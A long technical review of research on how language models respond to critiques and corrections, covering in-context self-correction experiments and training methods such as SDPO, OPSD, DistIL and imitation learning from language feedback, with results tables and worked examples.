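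Other explanations had less support. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about well-known subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Longer problems weren't consistently harder to correct, since Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication. The failures also weren't concentrated in the same questions across models. Of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed, all three failed only two.

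Part of the problem may be that the solver's input contains its own wrong answers. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that operate software by writing commands. Adding a failed command and its error message to the input made all six models more likely to write that command again. When the models always chose the most probable next word, they reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Confidence in an earlier answer can't explain this repetition, because the models would not otherwise have written these commands. Most of the effect came from the command's text, and the error message made little difference.

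It is less clear that copying explains the behaviour of larger models. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier attempts with a summary, which should reduce copying. Success rates hardly changed on programming and instruction-following tasks and fell by 6 to 14 points on three other tests. The summary may have kept some of the wrong answers, and it probably also lost details that the models needed.

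A model can also improve after a critique without using its content. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with particular misconceptions. Stronger models usually switched to the correct answer even when the feedback addressed a different misconception, which suggests that they just solved the problem again. A correct revision is therefore weak evidence that feedback worked. The comparison of explanations with bare verdicts is better evidence, and on AIME the explanations helped substantially.

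### Results on newer models

Later studies used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how far the gap has narrowed. They show that strong models now follow explicit requests well but still fail many hard problems after accurate hints.

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closest to repeating the 2025 experiment. It tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on difficult problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A teacher model saw the solution and gave hints after each wrong answer. Checks flagged a leaked answer in 0.3% of cases. Every model left many problems unsolved after several rounds of hints, though larger models generally did better. GPT-5 gained more from feedback than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on an applied mathematics test where their first answers were about equally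 accurate.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to describe how an equation's solution behaves at large distances. The teacher pointed out that it had wrongly assumed the solution to be small there. Gemini reasoned about the objection, rejected it and repeated its answer. After a second, more specific hint, it gave the same answer again, this time without reasoning. Further training on such exchanges made it more responsive to hints.

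Models do much better when the feedback states what the answer should contain. The checklist experiment by Lee and colleagues included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also one of the solvers in the 2025 study. With such feedback, the share of its answers that satisfied every point rose from 8.4% to 93.3% over five turns. Telling a model which point it missed is close to giving it an instruction, whereas a masked critique of an AIME solution can leave it several steps of mathematics to do.

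In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when it was given the requirements, and improved further when it was told which ones it had missed. It reached 31.3% unaided, 75.8% with the whole checklist but no verdicts, and 94.7% when it was told which points it had failed. When models received only half of the checklist points, they corrected those and made little progress on the others.

Even explicit feedback helped some models more than others. GPT-5 started at 27.5%, higher than almost any other model, but finished at only 79.0%, while o3-mini went from 19.5% to 98.2%. Llama 4 Maverick finished at 59.2%.

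Small models can also accept feedback almost every time if it leaves them nothing to work out. In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, where the correct answer is always that the text doesn't give enough information. On questions about age, its accuracy rose from 58.6% to 100% when the feedback stated the answer, and to 99.9% when the feedback only explained why the other options were biased. Liu and colleagues nonetheless conclude from the model's internal activity that it doesn't use external feedback effectively, but if so, this barely affected its answers on this simple task.

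Yen and colleagues provide the most recent evidence, from 16 models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They compared revision with the same number of independent attempts, each started from scratch. One test used specialist tasks with lists of requirements. The table shows how many of the requirements missed in the first attempt were met in the best later one, across five models with 30 tasks each.

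| What the model received | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, independent attempts | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| A critique by a model that had not seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique by a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

Only the informed critiques, written with access to the requirements, did better than starting afresh, although the others could be just as fluent. Even with informed critiques, the models left about a quarter of the missed requirements unrepaired, and they completed whole tasks much less often than they repaired individual requirements. Opus 4.7 completed none of the 30 tasks at the first attempt and half of them after five attempts with informed critiques. Gemini 3 Flash went from one completed task to eight.

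Bare verdicts were more useful in programming, at least to a strong model. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, because it could often work out why its program had failed. For two weaker programming models, the difference was at most 3.3 points. One of these, Qwen3 Coder Flash, resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions, which Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

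Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 842 revisions from four of the tests by how much of the feedback each one addressed. It judged that 44% addressed all of it, 34% some and 22% none. The 2025 study also used an AI model as the judge, but here the model assessed individual requests, which are easier to check than the overall reason for a failure.

Some of the unhelpful revisions came from leading models. In one task, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on ways to earn extra money, with instructions to decline other topics. A user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In each of its four revisions, it kept the argument about painting and changed only the kind of work it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task and passed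 on its fourth attempt.

A revision could also address all of the feedback and still fail because the model broke a requirement that its previous attempt had met. This was especially common in the specialist and instruction-following tasks, where an answer has to meet many requirements.

A model's skill at answering questions is also a poor predictor of its skill at using feedback. Across 26 combinations of model and test, Yen and colleagues compared how much a model gained from four further independent attempts with how much it gained from four revisions with feedback. The two gains had almost no correlation (−0.08).

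## How can correct answers and feedback train a model to do without them later?

A correction made in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. Developers can instead use the correct answer or critique during training, so that the model later answers better without it. The answer or critique is then privileged information, meaning that it is available in training but not when people use the model. It may come from a stored solution, a test program, written human criticism or logs of conversations. Most of these methods train the model on its own responses to the feedback, so they can teach little where the model fails to incorporate it.

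### Learning to revise

The first methods trained models to revise. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (Welleck, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-corrective learning, in which a program scores many answers to the same question and pairs worse answers with better ones. A second model, the corrector, then learns to turn the worse answer in each pair into the better one.

SCoRe, from Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, needs only one model. It answers twice, and a program checks both attempts against the stored answer, which the model never receives. The revision earns:

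reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong draft earns 1 + α, keeping a correct draft correct earns 1, and making a correct draft wrong earns −α. An earlier training stage keeps the drafts close to those of the original model, because otherwise the model tends to learn to write better drafts and leave them unchanged. Revision lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on competition mathematics by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards.

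Both methods still need a second pass when people use the model. Methods from 2026 try to improve the draft itself.

### Scoring the draft again with feedback

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher. In SDPO, both are the same model, but only the teacher receives the feedback. Training repeats four steps:

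1. The student writes a draft y in response to a question x.
2. The system collects feedback f, such as an error message or a correct answer that the model wrote in another attempt at the same question.
3. The teacher receives x and f and goes through the draft one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). It writes nothing new. At each position, it calculates how likely each possible next token would be, given the feedback.
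4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here π_θ gives the next-token probabilities of the model with parameters θ, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the draft before position t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The second distribution stays fixed during each update, so the student moves towards the teacher. To keep training stable, Hübotter and colleagues use a slowly changing copy of the model as the teacher and a symmetric version of the divergence.

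Suppose the draft dates *Frankenstein* to 1831, and the feedback is that 1831 is the year of the revised edition. Treating the year as a single token, the probabilities might be:

| Year | Student, without feedback | Teacher, with feedback | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| 1818 | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 |
| Any other | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

This position adds 0.70 × 1.95 − 0.20 × 1.39, or about 1.1, to the loss. The update makes 1831 less likely and 1818 more likely. At the words "was first published in", the feedback barely changes the probabilities, so the loss there is close to zero.

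The usual alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses a right-or-wrong reward. It samples several drafts and subtracts the group's average reward from each draft's reward. If two of eight drafts are correct, the average is 0.25, and every token of a wrong draft gets −0.25, including the harmless words before the year. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whereas with SDPO it can still learn from an error message.

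### Results against a right-or-wrong reward

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO and GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive programming problems. Qwen3-8B started at 27.9% and reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The problems were the same in training and evaluation, although training used only half of the tests. The comparison between the methods is fair, but the scores don't measure how well either model would do on new problems.

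On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a correct answer from another attempt, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO scored higher in seven of ten combinations of model and task. Most of the average gain came from one combination, Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO about 57%. On average, SDPO's answers were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

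The student's score depended on the kind of feedback. In a shorter programming run, it reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with the model's own correct solutions alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed draft to the teacher's instructions lowered the score to 44.5%. Before training, adding the draft also made the teacher more likely to repeat the failure: its new program produced the same result as the failed one in 30% of cases, up from 10%. Other researchers found similar repetition when a model's input contained its own mistakes.

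SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. A plausible reason is that a model that can't interpret error messages can't teach itself well from them.

### Learning from revisions and critiques

SDPO never asks the teacher for a new answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, do use a revision. Their model writes a draft, receives a critique and writes a second answer. The obvious training target is the two-turn return, the expected sum of the two rewards:

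J = E[r₀ + r₁]

The model can increase the two-turn return by getting better at using critiques, without improving its first answers. In the experiments, training on this return usually didn't improve first answers any more than ordinary one-turn training did.

Song and colleagues propose two additions. The first trains the model to produce the revision when given only the original question. Each revision is weighted by its reward minus the average reward of the drafts. If two of eight drafts were correct, a correct revision gets +0.75 and training makes it more likely, while a wrong one gets −0.25 and becomes less likely. If the average came from the revisions instead, eight correct revisions would each get a weight of zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

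The second addition trains the model to predict the critique c from the question x and draft y, with the loss −log p(c | x, y). Even a failed draft then provides a whole passage of text to learn from. The model can also criticise its own drafts later, although the gains level off after a few rounds.

The table shows scores for first answers, without any feedback at the time of answering. The learner was Llama 3.1 8B.

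| Task | Before training | One-turn reward | Two-turn return | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench story writing, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

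The gains over reward-only training were large on logic puzzles and small on mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems. The critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the learner, so part of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Replacing the critiques with a statement of whether the previous answer was correct made learning from revisions much less effective.

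Critiques can also help where no program can check the answer. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a method called GOLF on chat and creative writing. GOLF puts all the failed drafts for a question, with their critiques, into one input and asks the model for a better answer. When nearly all the drafts have failed, a successful revision replaces one of them in the training group. Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 24.3 to 50.2, while a method that used critiques without pooling the drafts reached 40.9. For Qwen3-8B, the margin over the best alternative was only 2.2 points. One language model supplied the rewards and critiques and another graded the results, so these scores reflect LLM judges' preferences.

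### Why a better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO assumes that a student who moves towards a better teacher will improve. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that a single step can do the opposite, even if the teacher earns a higher average reward and the update is an ideal one. Their counterexample has three possible answers: an excellent one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The following probabilities are an illustration of the same effect:

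| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0.425 |
| Teacher | 55% | 1% | 44% | 0.555 |
| Student after a small step | 8.3% | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.400 |

An ideal step on SDPO's loss multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher/student)^η, where η is the step size, here 0.1, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The mediocre answer loses the most probability because the teacher almost never gives it. Rescaling divides the lost probability among the other answers roughly in proportion to what they already had, so the bad answer, which started with four times the probability of the excellent one, gains more. In this example, the student would get worse before further steps eventually brought it up to the teacher's 0.555. In practice, training may stop early, and the teacher may change during training.

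SDPO compares student and teacher at each token separately, so the credit it gives an early token leaves out the later disagreements that token leads to. Agrawal and colleagues' second proof shows, for a two-step problem, that this method ends at a reward of 1/3, while the full calculation, which includes those later disagreements, reaches 2/5.

Their alternative, DistIL, minimises the cross-entropy −Σ q log p, where q is the teacher's distribution and p the student's, and passes later disagreements back to earlier tokens. In the three-answer example, an ideal step of the same size moves the student a tenth of the way straight towards the teacher, which raises its average reward to 0.438. DistIL generally scored higher than SDPO in experiments with Qwen3-8B on four sciences. SDPO's chance of solving a biology question at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after about 100 training steps.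 The proofs show only that a loss is possible, and SDPO's gains over GRPO suggest that such losses don't usually outweigh its benefits.

### When a worked solution damages reasoning

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to mathematics, in a method called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). "On-policy" means that the student trains on its own answers. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with a worked solution in its input. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of later research, reports that OPSD raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025, a test with only 30 problems, from 36.7% to a peak of 43.9%, before ending at 41.1%.

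OPSD's original loss is KL(teacher ‖ student), the reverse of SDPO's order. Apart from a constant, this equals the cross-entropy that DistIL uses at each token, so the three-answer example doesn't apply to it. OPSD can still make a model worse, as Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found with five reasoning models in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. The table shows average accuracy on three school competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 16 answers per problem.

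| Model | Before | After OPSD | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The 17% that other papers quote is the first row, a drop of 6.4 percentage points for the smallest model.

Kaur and colleagues used a symmetric divergence instead of the original loss, but a control experiment suggests that the worked solution caused much of the decline. With the larger Qwen3-8B as teacher and no solution, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also had the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. Scores dropped when the models could reason at length, up to 38,912 tokens. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they had learned to reason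 more briefly.

A teacher with the solution doesn't need to search for it, so it gives low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe" that often introduce a check or a change of approach. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the log ratio for the word "but" was −12.7, meaning the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. Students trained this way used fewer such words, even after accounting for their shorter answers. Kaur and colleagues say this doesn't prove that the missing words caused the drop.

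*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo et al., 2026) reports larger losses with SDPO. When the teacher had full solutions, a 7B reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%. In a simpler test, fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view lowered its AIME 2024 score from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct answers it had written unaided lowered the score only to 51.0%. The answers written with help contained few signs of the search that the model needs when it works alone.

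Kim and colleagues also penalised ten words that express doubt during ordinary GRPO training. Scores fell, though less than with SDPO. This is better evidence than word counts that suppressing these words lowers scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found that the teacher discouraged the words both in a set-up where training helped and in one where it did harm. Reducing the training pressure on these words barely changed how often the student used them.

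### How much does the solution contribute?

Even when OPSD helps, giving the teacher the solution may not be the reason. Qwen3 models have a switch for long reasoning, and many OPSD experiments turn it on for the teacher but off when the student writes its training answers. The student can then learn from the teacher's long reasoning mode, whether or not the teacher has the solution.

Qiu and Agarwal separated these effects in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026). After 100 training steps, students whose teachers had only the problem scored higher than students whose teachers also had the solution, by 15.2 points at 4B and 8.6 points at 8B. The difference at 1.7B was too small to be clear. These scores are for direct answers, with long reasoning off. Much of the gain therefore comes from making direct answers more like those the model could already give with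 long reasoning on, which can save computation but isn't a new ability learned from the solutions.

The teachers could use the solutions to answer problems. On problems that the 4B model had failed 12 times, its accuracy was 1.1% without the solution and 64.2% with it. But when the teachers judged whether part of a student's answer was correct so far, they recognised only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty passages, even with the solution. Some of their verdicts were unreadable and counted as wrong, which lowers these figures somewhat. Finding an error was harder than writing a correct answer, as in the earlier experiments on mistakes in step-by-step solutions.

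Zhang and colleagues kept the final answer the same and varied how much reasoning came with it, from none to a full record averaging 4,916 tokens. The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on similar problems after 100 steps.

| What the teacher received besides the problem | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.8 points |
| The answer to a different problem | +1.7 points |
| The correct answer | +2.4 points |
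| A polished solution | +3.1 points |
| The full record of reasoning | +2.4 points |

More than half of the largest gain appeared even without any privileged information. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage was no longer statistically clear after correcting for testing several versions. In a second model, SmolLM3-3B, the full record added a clearer 2 points halfway through training. When the students trained on long reasoning instead of direct answers, the gains became losses for both models. In another comparison, *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a teacher given the solution to an unrelated problem produced better results, averaged over five models, than a teacher given only the correct answer.

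### Which privileged information helps?

Robert and Qader propose a test from robotics, under which privileged information is safe if the student can work it out from what it will have later. In one driving experiment, the teacher knew the exact layout of the road, while the student had only a camera. The student could learn from the teacher because the camera images showed the layout. A model solving a new problem can't see the worked solution in the same way, so it may copy the teacher's certainty without the knowledge that justified it.

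On this basis, Robert and Qader rank a bare final answer as the riskiest information and feedback on errors among the safest. The evidence supports only part of this ranking. In one experiment they cite, a student trained by a stronger teacher scored 59.5% on a Chinese examination test when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0% when it had no privileged information, and 71.3% when it had step-by-step hints. But Kaur and colleagues found that a bare answer damaged long reasoning less than a full solution did.

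The evidence for feedback based on the student's own draft is more consistent. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copied the correct steps of the student's answer and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these critiques produced scores 5.3 points higher than training with reference solutions. The critiques changed the teacher's preferences mainly at the errors, whereas reference solutions changed them throughout the draft, even where the student was right. The error messages used in SDPO are also specific to a draft, which may help explain its good results in programming.

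The range of tasks also matters. Kim and colleagues point out that SDPO's chemistry questions came from only six types of problem, so a model could drop much of its checking and still do well. In their own mathematics experiments, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 training problems but fell behind GRPO with 512, and its scores on unfamiliar problems dropped below those of the original model. Such training therefore suits a narrow, repetitive job better than general reasoning.

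Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and much of it from the Qwen family. It also concerns reasoning more than facts. When a model lacks a fact, such as a publication date, the aim is for it to memorise the privileged information. Kaur and colleagues didn't test self-distillation for adding knowledge, and their results on mathematics may not apply to that use.

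## How does written human criticism train a model to answer better the first time?

Most of the experiments described so far used critiques from programs or other language models. An older method uses critiques written by people. The model revises its drafts according to the critiques, then learns to write the revisions without seeing the critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) refined it and named it imitation learning from language feedback (ILF).

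### What a choice between two answers leaves out

The usual way to train a model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning uses its predictions as scores.

Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. It doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected answer, or whether the preferred one was any good. Scores on a scale don't show what was wrong either. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of one answer that is correct but repetitive and another that is short but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need different corrections.

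Not every critique names the correction. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) point out that a comment such as "You are talking nonsense!" gives a chatbot's developers little more information than a thumbs-down. Critiques also take annotators longer than comparisons, about three times as long in the 2023 ILF study.

### One summary through the loop

The 2022 experiment used posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one of them, a woman asked for advice about Mother's Day. Her post went through five steps:

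1. **Draft.** InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarised the post. The summary mentioned that her boyfriend had invited her to spend the day with his parents, that she felt weird about it, and that she wondered whether it was too soon.
2. **Critique.** One of the researchers wrote that the summary was mostly correct but left out two facts. The couple had not yet talked about a future together, and she couldn't spend the day with her own mother, which was partly why he had invited her.
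3. **Revisions.** InstructGPT received the post, the draft and the critique, and wrote 20 new summaries.
4. **Selection.** A program converted the critique and each revision into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. It kept the revision whose embedding was closest to that of the critique. This revision included both the missing talk about the future and the absent mother.
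5. **Fine-tuning.** GPT-3 learned to write the selected revision from the post and its title alone, without the draft or the critique.

When InstructGPT was asked to improve the summary without a critique, it repeated the draft word for word. A randomly chosen revision written with the critique left out the woman's mother and advised her to go. The revision selected for its similarity to the critique was better, but it dropped her question about whether the visit was too soon. Selecting this way favours revisions that mention the missing facts, but it doesn't ensure that they keep what the draft got right.

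The 2023 version changed the selection step. InstructGPT wrote five revisions and was then asked, in five different wordings, whether each one followed the critique. The program kept the revision with the highest average probability of a "yes".

### The training objective

ILF amounts to fine-tuning on the best revision. Scheurer and colleagues derive this from a more general aim. Let c be the post, x a possible summary and R(x) a score for its quality. An ideal model would write each summary with a probability that rises with its score:

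p*(x) ∝ exp(βR(x))

The constant β sets how strongly the ideal model favours high scores. Training should bring the real model, π_θ, close to this ideal by maximising:

Σ p*(x) log π_θ(x | c)

Nobody can compute this sum over every possible summary or sample from p* directly, so ILF samples from an easier distribution q, called the proposal distribution. To produce a sample, the model writes a draft, a person criticises it, and the model revises it. Each revision x needs an importance weight, p*(x)/q(x), to correct for how often this process produces it. If two revisions are equally good but one is twice as likely to appear, the more likely one should get half the weight of the other.

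Calculating q(x) would mean adding up every draft and critique that could have led to the revision. Scheurer and colleagues instead assume that q is constant, so that all the sampled revisions are about equally likely under the proposal distribution. It then cancels out, and the weight of revision i is:

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

With β = 10, three revisions that score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 get weights of about 88%, 12% and 1%. As β grows, the weight of the best revision x* approaches 100%, and the objective becomes log π_θ(x* | c).

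The constant q isn't justified by the argument that good human critiques make all the samples about equally good, because equally good summaries can differ greatly in how likely the model is to write them. But the assumption matters little here, because as β grows, the highest-scoring revision takes all the weight whatever the values of q. The score R is a more serious weakness, because in practice it measures how well a revision follows the critique, which is only a substitute for the revision's quality.

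Later evidence also supports leaving such weights out. Song and colleagues tested importance weights in their related method, where each weight is a product over all the tokens of the revision. If every token in a 100-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Weights this extreme made training unstable, and dropping them gave better results. Fine-tuning only on successful revisions did worse than their method, which also learns from failed ones.

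### What the summarization experiments found

ILF needs a model that can follow a critique. To test this ability with simple edits, Scheurer and colleagues gave models sentences with up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three particular ones without changing anything else. The 2023 version of the test counted any deviation from the correct sentence as a failure. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%, and the two smaller versions less than 2%.

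The 2022 study then trained GPT-3 on revisions based on only 100 critiques. The trained model's summaries beat those that Reddit users had written for their own posts 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised drafts. However, the test used only 100 posts, and the researchers both wrote the critiques and judged the summaries.

In 2023, an ILF model trained using 100 critiques from hired annotators did no better than one trained on the drafts, and worse than the instruction-following model that had written the drafts. The next table shows results with 5,000 training examples. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the model's summary to one written by an annotator, counting ties as half. The two evaluations used different sets of competing summaries, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

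| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following model, no further training | 22.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned on its drafts | 27.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| ILF | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Instruction-following model, best of 64 answers | – | 45.1% |
| ILF, best of 64 answers | – | 50.8% |

ILF's lead over training on human summaries could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of almost two points. Even a tie is surprising, because people preferred the human summaries to the drafts 83.2% of the time, but preferred the selected revisions to the drafts only 69.1% of the time. One possible reason is that GPT-3 could learn to imitate the revisions more easily, because it already gave them a higher probability than the human summaries.

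The critiques explain only part of the improvement. Revisions written without a critique beat the drafts 59.4% of the time. With a critique, a random revision won 63.9% of the time, and ILF's selection added about five points. The selected revisions fixed the most important problem in 57.4% of cases, compared with 30.8% for revisions written without a critique. Many of the training examples therefore still had the fault the annotator had named. Length also mattered, since the longest revision beat a random one 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the revision ILF selected. Because 77% of the critiques were about missing content, longer revisions may often have been more complete.

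For the last two rows of the table, Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on 5,000 human comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries. ILF with the reward model reached 50.8%, about even with the annotators. Most of the gain came from the comparisons and the extra sampling, since the instruction-following model reached 45.1% with the reward model and no ILF training. The study did not test the reward model with the model trained on human summaries, and that combination might have done just as well.

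Repeating the loop had mixed results. A model trained on three rounds of 100 critiques each did no better than one trained on 300 critiques from the first round. A fresh copy of GPT-3 trained on the revisions from all three rounds together beat the same baseline 55.6% of the time. Training in stages may have made the first model forget what it learned in earlier rounds.

### Learning from critiques of code

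Programs are easier to evaluate than summaries because tests can check them. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) applied ILF to CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter programming model, using the short Python exercises in MBPP.

One exercise asks for the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorted the list and added the first three numbers, even if some were negative. The critique explained that the program should ignore negative numbers and zero, and the repaired version removed them before sorting.

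Chen and colleagues collected critiques only for exercises that the model had failed in all 30 attempts. People also repaired the programs with as few changes as possible. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 44 of these examples to act as a separate reviser. Given human critiques for 128 other exercises, the reviser produced at least one working program for 78 of them. The researchers then trained the final model to write one working program for each solved exercise from the exercise alone. The table shows results on 100 test exercises.

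| Training data | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Programs repaired by people | 33% | 68% |
| ILF | 36% | 68% |
| Critiques and repairs by InstructGPT, better version | 25% | 59% |

A ten-point gain from 78 examples is large. But ILF's three-point lead over human repairs is small on 100 exercises, and its reviser was also trained on 44 additional human repairs. The comparison with InstructGPT doesn't isolate the value of human critiques either, because InstructGPT replaced both the human critics and the trained reviser. Still, its critiques were clearly worse. In a sample of 50, 14% listed nothing to fix in programs that had failed their tests and 8% were irrelevant, while the human critiques had neither fault.

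In the same experiment, a small model, CodeGen-Mono, also learned to follow critiques. Before training, it repaired 2% of the programs in one attempt, and 0.4% when the critiques belonged to other exercises. After training on 44 examples, it repaired 19%. It did worse when a critique covered several bugs, so splitting the critique into separate steps might help. Shi and colleagues likewise trained a 3-billion-parameter model to correct chatbot replies using people's comments. Adding its corrections to the chatbot's training data worked better than using only corrections written by people.

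### Discarding or keeping the critique

ILF discards the critique once the model has revised the draft. Later methods skip the revision and keep the critique in the input during training, so the model learns to write the original answer when given the feedback that this answer received. The model can also learn from bad answers this way, because they are paired with negative feedback. When people use the model, its input includes the feedback that a good answer would receive.

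Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, tested this idea with a method called ALT. To reduce toxic language, they labelled each answer with one of five phrases, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and later asked for "nontoxic" answers. ALT's toxicity score was 62% lower than that of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Part of this difference may come from changes to the scoring service since the older PPO result. On the current service, ALT scored about 45% lower than a similar method that used abstract labels instead of words.

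For Reddit summaries, ALT matched PPO with 19,000 training posts instead of 116,000, although it sampled 96 summaries for each post. The feedback consisted of short phrases based on a reward model's scores, so it carried little more information than the scores. When GPT-3.5 wrote longer, unrestricted critiques instead, ALT's summaries were no better than those of the model it started from.

Luo and colleagues had more success with full critiques. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to write an answer o to a question x, given feedback c. In the ideal case:

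π(o | x, c) ∝ π₀(o | x) · p(c | x, o)

Here π₀ is the original model, and p(c | x, o) is the probability that the answer receives that feedback. Suppose the original model answers correctly 10% of the time, and a reviewer writes "correct and clear" on 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Asking the model for an answer that earns this comment raises the chance that the answer is correct to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

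After this training, the model repeatedly answers questions with praise in its input, receives new critiques and learns from the results. On five mathematics tests, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the initial training and to 38.7% after the repeated rounds. Training with GRPO on numerical scores from the same reviewer reached 38.4%, so full critiques had no clear advantage over scores on these tests.

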